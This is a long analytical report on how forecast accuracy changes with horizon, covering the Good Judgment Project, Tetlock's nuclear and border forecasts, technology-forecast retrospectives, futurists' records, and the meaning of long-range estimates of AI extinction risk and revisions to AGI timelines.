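The intelligence research agency IARPA wrote the questions, and five university teams competed to answer them. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Another was whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, the questions typically resolved within 12 months.

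The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, assigned its volunteers at random to work alone or in groups, and gave some of them training in probability. They could revise a forecast until the question closed. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report on 743 people who took part in both of the first two years. The 199 questions stayed open for 109 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. The average Brier score was 0.15, against 0.27 for treating every possible answer as equally likely. (The published figures use the doubled version of the score.)

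*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) covers all four years, with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The average forecast came 76 days before its question resolved.

| Group | Mean Brier score per question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained volunteers working alone | 0.189 | 0.162 |
| Trained volunteers in groups | 0.136 | 0.100 |
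| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 0.032 |

The superforecasters' mean error is about three times their median error, so a minority of questions produced most of their total error. The half of the questions they forecast best contributed less than a fifth of it.

These scores measure people against chance and each other, but not against a rule such as predicting "no change". According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which some of the team's members wrote, the team also had no forecasts from statistical models for most of the questions.

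### Superforecasters at 300 days

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for AI Impacts (Kokotajlo, 2019), quotes the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This held across all four years of the tournament.

The comparison shows the size of the superforecasters' lead, but not how quickly anyone's accuracy fell. The superforecasters' average error was about half that of untrained volunteers working alone. If the ratio was similar at 100 days, the superforecasters' error could have grown by half over the next 200 days and still been smaller than the volunteers' error at 100 days.

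The forecasts at 300 days also cover a different set of questions, because they leave out any that were open for less time than that. If the 300 days run to the actual resolution, which is how Friedman and colleagues measure lead time, the sorting problem in Dillon's analysis applies here too. For example, one question, open from 21 February to 30 December 2012, asked whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu that year. The tournament closed such questions as soon as the event happened, so a forecast could be 300 days from resolution only if there was no outbreak before mid-December. Questions on which nothing happened therefore make up a larger share of the long-range forecasts, and forecasters who expect little to change do well on those questions.

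There is better evidence that skill lasted for at least several months. Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to one of seven levels, similar to the verbal scale that US intelligence analysts use, which made the superforecasters' mean Brier score 40% worse. They also set aside the easiest late forecasts and divided the rest into three equal groups by time to resolution. Rounding reduced accuracy in all three groups, the longest of which probably starts at around three months. If the forecasts made long before resolution had been little more than guesses, rounding would not have made them less accurate.

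Mellers and colleagues also sorted the questions by how long they ran, and found that people who did well on questions lasting weeks tended to do well on questions lasting about a year when the subject stayed the same. Skill carried over less well to a new subject, since superforecasters did worse than AI specialists at forecasting AI benchmarks two years ahead.

### Experts one to five years ahead

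In an earlier study, Tetlock asked specialists to forecast politics one, three and five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. The questions began in the late 1980s and included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

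Kokotajlo gives a harsher account, writing that many of the experts did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They say the study did not show that experts were no better than chance. It also couldn't show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on forecasts that far ahead.

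### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also collected some longer-range forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones resolved in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also assessed 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a transfer of territory between Russia and Ukraine.

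All forecasts in a group had the same deadline, so early-resolution bias does not arise. The table shows Brier scores for experts on each subject, other participants and two baselines. One baseline uses base rates calculated from the actual outcomes, which gives it an unfair advantage.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
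| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores for forecasts about proliferation and borders got worse at longer horizons, but so did the baselines' scores, because more things change in 25 years than in five. The proliferation experts had about two-thirds less error than the base rate at ten years and about one-half less at 25. On borders, both experts and non-experts had about one-third less error than the base rate at five and ten years, but only about one-seventh less at 25.

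In forecasts looking 25 years ahead, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while border experts gave 37% and 14%. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that decision-makers should prefer the proliferation experts' forecasts no matter how probable an event must be before they act, but found no such advantage for the border experts' forecasts.

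Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a nuclear bomb are better understood than the causes of border changes. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

However, only those three countries changed status. They count as five events because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Pakistan's nuclear tests also followed India's within the same year. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is. There were also only four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

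Tetlock had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and he and his colleagues attributed the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also extrapolated the trend in the scores and projected that border forecasts would become as bad as always saying 50% just after 50 years. But 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. The border forecasts had already lost most of their advantage over the base rate by 25 years.

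### Nuclear war over a century

The 1997 group also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The figures in brackets are the average forecasts expressed as a constant chance per year, calculated with the formula used for the Millennium Prize forecasts.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% (0.5%) | 13% (1.4%) |
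| 25 years | 11% (0.5%) | 18% (0.8%) |
| 50 years | 29% (0.7%) | 30% (0.7%) |
| 100 years | 40% (0.5%) | 42% (0.5%) |

The experts' forecasts are consistent with a fairly steady yearly risk. The other forecasters' answers imply a much higher yearly risk in the first decade than over the whole century. These forecasters may have expected the world to become safer, but people also tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up.

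Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts have the better scores so far. This is very weak evidence that they understood the risk better. They gave an 89% chance to 25 years without nuclear war and the others gave 82%, so the outcome favours the experts by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. Even a much longer record might not show which group made better 100-year forecasts, because the two groups' forecasts are almost the same.

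Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and this correlation was stronger for the 100-year forecasts (0.77) than for the ten-year ones (0.55).

### How policy differs from capability

"No change" is a much stronger baseline for policy than for AI benchmarks, because a law stays as it is until enough people agree to change it. On a benchmark, "no change" is usually a poor forecast, because many companies are trying to raise the record and it can never fall. The specialists Tetlock studied found "no change" to be a strong baseline for policy.

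Scores can also improve simply because less time is left, as with the Millennium Prize forecasts. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing within a year, spread evenly over the year, and forecasters learn only that it has not passed yet.

| Time to deadline | Correct forecast if the bill has not passed | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 0.21 |
| 3 months | 8.5% | 0.08 |
| 1 month | 2.9% | 0.03 |

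The expected score improves sevenfold even if no one learns more about the politics. An analyst would have to compare AI policy forecasts with this automatic decline to find out whether forecasters gain insight as a deadline approaches.

In practice, the chance of an event is rarely spread evenly over time, because legislatures and regulators work to a calendar. If a parliament will vote in the last week before the deadline, a forecast made a month ahead may be hardly better than one made a year ahead. By contrast, once a law has passed with a set compliance date, forecasters can be fairly confident about that date years in advance, unless lawmakers postpone it.

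A single decision can also reverse a policy trend. A president can change policy with one executive order, and a court or a successor can undo it. Progress on benchmarks often continues despite one company's mistakes, because other laboratories can pursue research that it abandons. Extrapolating a trend is therefore less reliable for policy than for benchmarks, even over a few months.

### The State of AI Report's predictions

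Metaculus' 2023 analysis of its AI questions combined policy questions with capability questions, so its scores don't show how accurate the site's users were on policy alone. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a smaller record. It publishes predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

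The report labels seven of these predictions as policy, and counts three hits, three partial hits and one miss. But some of the others also depend on governments, and one of the seven is about what AI companies would do. The next table lists twelve predictions that depend mainly on politicians, regulators, courts or international bodies.

| Year made | Prediction for the next 12 months | Grade |
|---|---|---|
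| 2018 | The government of a developed country blocks a US or Chinese takeover of a leading machine-learning company | Miss |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Hit |
| 2022 | An elected US, UK or EU politician backs regulating AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories | Miss |
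| 2023 | US or UK regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2023 | A generative AI company faces investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2024 | Early enforcement of the EU's AI Act is softer than expected | Partial |
| 2024 | A foreign state's investment of over $10 billion in a US laboratory leads to a national security review | Partial |
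| 2025 | "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss |
| 2025 | An AI-driven cyberattack leads to the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial |
| 2025 | President Trump orders a ban on state AI laws and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial |

Both predictions that something would not happen (the Arm purchase and progress on global governance) were hits. All the others except the one about the AI Act were that officials would take some new step, and only one of those nine was a hit.

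Four of the nine predictions were partial hits, but a strict question would probably have resolved no on all four. The report's explanation for the election prediction is "Not yet, but there's still time." The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but no attack had prompted an emergency debate. Foreign states formed partnerships to build infrastructure but did not invest directly in laboratories. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the Supreme Court had not struck it down. On a strict reading, always predicting "no" would have been right on eight of the nine.

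The predictions often had the right subject but too much detail. Three of the four partial hits required two events to happen within a year. If there was a 60% chance that Trump would issue the order and, if he did, a 10% chance that the Supreme Court would strike it down in time, the chance of both was 6%.

These results are not a fair test of forecasting skill, because the report gives no probabilities. Its authors may have known that many of the predictions were unlikely and included them because they were interesting. They also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. For example, they predicted in 2022 that investors would put over $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment. They counted this prediction as correct because Anthropic, which also sells AI models, raised up to $4 billion.

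Every prediction has the same one-year horizon, so the record can't show how accuracy on AI policy changes with time. It does suggest that forecasters should start from "no change" when asked about a specific new rule. The report's predictions for 2027 include one such rule, a US state requirement that businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents.

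## Technology forecasts checked after ten years or more

Almost no probability forecasts about AI are old enough to check after a decade, apart from the ten-year answers in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Forecasts of technology in general go back much further, and several people have graded large collections of them at horizons of ten to fifty years. The share graded as correct ranges from 3% to 76%. The forecasters varied in skill, but the graders also used very different rules.

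### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In his 2019 study, Muehlhauser looked for systematic checks of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few but concluded that he could learn little from them.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This was wrong if it meant a single vaccine against everything, but vaccines against particular diseases had existed for decades. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to grade. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city ends, and the sources that later checkers found had no figures for 2000.

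Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Their forecasts usually lack a baseline for comparison, so many correct forecasts may only mean that the forecaster chose easy subjects.

Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who made or funded long-range studies never went back to check them, even the best-known ones. Different forecasters seldom answered the same questions, so it is hard to say which methods worked.

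### Hit rates and the width of the target

The largest checks come from the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce. It first checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In a larger review in 2012, the group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to verify 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts were again the most accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

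The consultancy counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. In the 2013 paper, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14% of longer ones.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a review of long-term forecasts only, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins graded 435 forecasts from 16 documents, of which 128 were about technology and the rest about subjects such as population, energy and the economy. This time the hit rate did not fall as the time to resolution grew.

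| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

Mullins concluded that forecasts at all three horizons beat an uninformed guess and that none was better than the others. But the 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider window, 19 years for a 30-year forecast compared with 7 years for a 10-year one. The last column comes from Mullins's calculation of how often an event would fall inside the window by luck if it were equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Forecasters did almost three times as well as chance at ten years, but they may have done hardly any better than chance beyond 20 years.

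Muehlhauser does not find this calculation convincing. It assumes that every event eventually happens, but Mullins found a date for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. The chance of a lucky hit was therefore probably lower at all horizons. Longer forecasts also had a wider window for a hit, so a flat hit rate still means they were less precise.

The choice of documents seems to matter at least as much as the horizon. For forecasts of more than ten years, the same consultancy using the same rule found a hit rate of 14% in its earlier review and 35% in its later one. Subject matter can't explain the difference, because the technology forecasts in the later review scored 37%. In that review, a 1970s NASA report had 19 hits out of 28, and a 1964 RAND study had 11 out of 61. Almost all of the forecasts that relied on expert opinion came from the RAND study, so Mullins's finding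 that trend analysis beats expert opinion depends heavily on one document.

### Military technology in 2020

Forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead did far better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), though not every scientist graded every statement. The average grade was 0.76.

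Kott and Perconti checked whether the technology existed by 2020. They rated a statement entirely true if anyone in the world had by then built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. This rule doesn't penalize a forecast when the technology arrives early. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would rate the forecast entirely true, but Mullins would count it as a miss because the window would not open until 2012.

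Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably lowered the score. They left out vague statements, which may have raised it. They also pooled forecasts from people who disagreed with each other, so the 0.76 score doesn't describe any particular forecaster's record. For example, one forecast was that an aerial gunship would have an electromagnetic gun by 2020, and another was that no ground or air platform would have one.

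An older study found a less favourable result over a similar time span. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts "good and timely".

That list also shows why a hit rate can't be compared with a Brier score. About 45% of the forecasts were right, and Muehlhauser reads "very likely" as a probability of 90–95%. At 95%, the Brier score would be

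0.45 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.50

which is twice as bad as always saying 50%. If Kahn and Wiener had meant 45%, the same hits and misses would have scored 0.25. Even that would show no ability to tell which of the 100 innovations would happen. The hit rate is the same in both cases.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

Graders of individual futurists disagree even more. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation that Muehlhauser worked for, commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction. The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, taken from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists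 Seems ... Fine*.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and the overall record "fine".

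These percentages are only a loose test of timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the clear hits and misses had dates, dealt only with technology and were rated as difficult, and 11 of those were right. The percentages also leave out the ambiguous cases. Counting those as wrong would lower the combined hit rate from 44% to 37%.

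The blogger Dan Luu checked predictions by well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and reached a much harsher verdict. He rated 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions as correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Most of the others on the list had made predictions that were too vague to score or were mainly for dates still to come.

Part of the disagreement is about grading. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Arb may also have been lenient. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade predictions from an Asimov article with Arb's scoring system. Its grades were generally harsher than Arb's, so Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer. The grades then matched on seven of ten predictions. Ten predictions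 from one article are too few to show how lenient Arb was overall.

The forecasters also differed in boldness. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions said progress would be unexciting, and that some of Heinlein's ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Most of Luu's futurists expected change to accelerate almost everywhere. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain in the United States at about 0.2 years per year. A cautious forecaster can have a high hit rate without knowing more about the future, so comparing Clarke's hit rate with Kurzweil's partly measures how bold their predictions were.

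Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 allow one comparison across horizons with the same forecaster and starting date. Karnofsky describes two projects that scored them. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as false or weakly false, while among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The decline is what one would expect from someone who extrapolates growth rates that are too high, though the two sets contained different predictions and the later ones may have been bolder.

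Past forecasters can look more accurate than they were when they are judged by remembered or selected examples. Kott and Perconti mention that in 2014 the press widely praised Asimov's 1964 forecasts as highly accurate, based on selected examples. Arb's fuller count found that he was wrong more often than right. Luu found better forecasters outside the Wikipedia list, including the early leaders of Microsoft and the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time. But Luu chose them from memory because they had done well, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Their success can suggest methods worth testing, but it doesn't show how often people with similar knowledge are right.

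### Old predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

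Every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong, but this is weak evidence about how accuracy changes with horizon. Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions anyone can score are those that named too early a date. The effect is the reverse of early-resolution bias, since it makes the people who expected AI soonest look worst. Even after human-level AI arrives, the 95 predictions will test accuracy on only one event.

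### How far the results apply to AI

Computing has been easier to forecast than most technologies. Kott and Perconti's graders gave forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to a trend that forecasters could extend, since computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

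Some of this advantage may come from the grading. If a forecast counts as correct whenever the technology exists by the deadline, more forecasts about a fast-moving field will count as correct, including those for technologies that arrived decades early. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fye and colleagues penalised early arrivals and still found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others.

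The choice of scoring rule can determine whether an AI forecast counts as a success. In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition was 2051, but AI was able to do so by 2026. That forecast is already a success by Kott and Perconti's standard. It is a miss by Mullins's because AI reached that level before 2040, when the window for a 35-year forecast would open.

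These hit rates don't count technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, and point out that failing to foresee an important technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears. A list of AI milestones has the same limitation, since checking whether AI has folded laundry or won at poker doesn't show whether the forecasters left out what turned out to matter most.

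The pace of change also affects how far ten years of experience with other technologies can guide a ten-year forecast of AI. In the Our World in Data tournament, forecasters expected the computation used to train the largest models to double about every ten months, and it doubled about every seven. If that error lasted for ten years, the forecast would be too low by a factor of

2^(120/7 − 120/10) ≈ 35

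If a quantity were forecast to double every ten years but doubled every seven, the same proportional error in the doubling time would make a ten-year forecast too low by a factor of only 1.35. Computation may not keep growing so fast, and many forecasts about AI concern slower things, such as its effects on employment. But where AI does grow that quickly, an error in the growth rate can make a ten-year forecast useless, even though the same error would hardly matter for most other technologies.

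## What the record implies for long-range estimates of AI risk

The most disputed forecasts about AI cover decades and concern harm as well as technology. No resolved forecast tests them directly, but the record shows how errors grow over a few years, and forecasters' revisions provide a partial check before the questions resolve.

### The estimates in dispute

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people also disagreed widely within each group. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

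Some estimates from outside the tournament are much higher. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

| Forecaster | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
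| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | about 5% |
| Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters | AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | about 50% |

These figures are answers to different questions, since a takeover might leave people alive and the last estimate has no deadline. Even so, differences in wording are unlikely to explain a range this wide. Samotsvety and the superforecasters both have excellent short-range records, but given the earlier finding that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about risk, those records are no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

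Other warnings include no number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who made the Olympiad bet, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Nobody can score that statement, because "meaningful" could be 1% or 30%.

Risk estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results pointed to a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but had no test of this to cite.

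### Why short-range scores do not test them

Suppose the true risk is 3%, and someone could observe many independent worlds that each develop AI. The number of worlds needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extinction is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.03) ≈ 99

If the true risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, we would need to observe 787 independent worlds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one extinction. We can observe only one world, and if humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' median of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97).

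If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any record people can examine will therefore show zero extinctions, whatever the risk was. This resembles early-resolution bias, except that waiting longer does not remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long record on other subjects would not help either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, with those chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true chance, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

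That conclusion is too strong. Their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each separately, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the log score. A test made up only of very unlikely events could be far smaller. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 one-in-a-million events should expect three to happen. Almost certainly none will, and if 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none.

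Researchers could therefore find out whether particular people exaggerate small risks. The institute's employee wrote that few people had studied forecasts of low probabilities and that the institute had a project under way. But someone who exaggerates the risk of a dam failure may not exaggerate the risk from AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but poorly calibrated on when general AI will arrive.

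### How errors grow with time

In the AI Digest survey, AI companies' revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast after one year. The size of a similar error after five years would depend on whether forecasters make a new mistake each year or repeat the same one.

If each year's error is independent, some errors cancel out, and the typical error after t years is a factor of 1.9^√t. If forecasters misjudge the growth rate by the same amount every year, the errors compound without cancelling, and the factor is 1.9^t.

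| Years ahead | Independent errors | Same misjudged growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 613 |

The AI record fits a constant error in the growth rate better than independent yearly errors, though the evidence covers only a few series and at most three years. In the Our World in Data tournament, the professionals' forecast of supercomputer speed was too high by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 2.3 after three. A constant error in the growth rate would have produced a factor of about 2.2 by the third year, and independent errors about 1.6.

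Their forecast for the largest training run fits neither pattern. It was too low by a factor of 8 after one year and 17 after three, so most of the error arose in the first year. A sudden jump that year, followed by a smaller error in the growth rate, would produce this result.

Mistakes about growth rates do not last forever. Metaculus users overestimated training computation in one tournament and underestimated it in the next. The ten-year figure of 613 shows how fast an error would compound if it persisted, so it is not a realistic estimate of a ten-year forecast's error.

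Large errors in a quantity can also mean fairly small errors in a date. The companies' revenue grew about 4.75-fold in the year, whereas the median forecast implied 2.5-fold growth from the correct starting point. If both rates continued, revenue would reach the level forecast for year five after

5 × ln(2.5) / ln(4.75) ≈ 2.9 years

A factor of 25 in revenue would therefore correspond to a timing error of about two years. That error matters a lot to someone planning for 2030, but much less to a forecast of whether something will happen by 2100.

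### Revisions as a test

One check on forecasts does not require waiting for them to resolve. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance today, but expects to say 20% next year, should already be saying 20%. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later:

probability now = expected probability later

Upward and downward revisions need not be equally common. A forecaster at 10% might have a one-in-three chance of moving up to 30% and a two-in-three chance of moving down to zero. Most revisions would then be downward, but the average revised forecast would still be 10%.

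The rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates. Suppose general AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year. The median arrival date is then always 34 years away, so a forecaster would have said 2050 in 2016 and, if general AI had not arrived, 2060 in 2026. Without any news, median dates should drift later. When they stay the same or move earlier, forecasters have usually seen faster progress than they expected.

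The next table shows how several groups revised their forecasts. The dates are those by which the group gave an even chance.

| Group and forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, human-level AI | 2058 (2016 survey) | 2060 (2019 survey) |
| Researchers who answered both surveys, human-level AI | 2062 (2016) | 2076 (2019) |
| AI researchers, human-level AI | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
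| AI researchers, automation of all occupations | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 50 years away | about 5 years away (2025) |
| LEAP experts, AI's impact by 2040 (10-point scale) | 7.86 (2025) | 8.06 (2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters, same question | 7.50 (2025) | 7.89 (2026) |

In the researcher surveys, the date for human-level AI hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, in the 2023 survey. Anyone who predicted that revision from the earlier ones would have missed the jump. Each survey also had mostly different respondents, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Zhang and colleagues report that the only people in the table who answered two of these surveys gave a second date 14 years later than their first.

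Metaculus's date for general AI moved much further, but a single large revision is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Suppose the site's users once gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and later gave it 50%. Half of well-calibrated forecasts that reach 50% come true, so if more than a fifth of the 10% forecasts reached 50%, more than 10% of the events would happen and the original forecasts would have been too low. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore see up to a fifth of their 10% forecasts rise to 50%.

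The surveys and Metaculus also aren't independent tests, because their forecasters follow the same news.

The LEAP panel provides a cleaner comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The average rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved more than a point up and 11% more than a point down.

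One modest revision cannot show whether the next will be in the same direction. If the averages keep rising each time the institute repeats the question, we will have stronger evidence that the panel adjusts too slowly.

In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

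These years assume that AGI arrives this century, but people often mistake them for the dates by which the panel gives AGI an even chance overall. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, so their overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

Some forecasters with very early dates have instead moved them later. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Alexander says that forecasters underestimate AI every year. If forecasters know this and expect it to continue, they should raise their forecasts now, and their later revisions should go in both directions.

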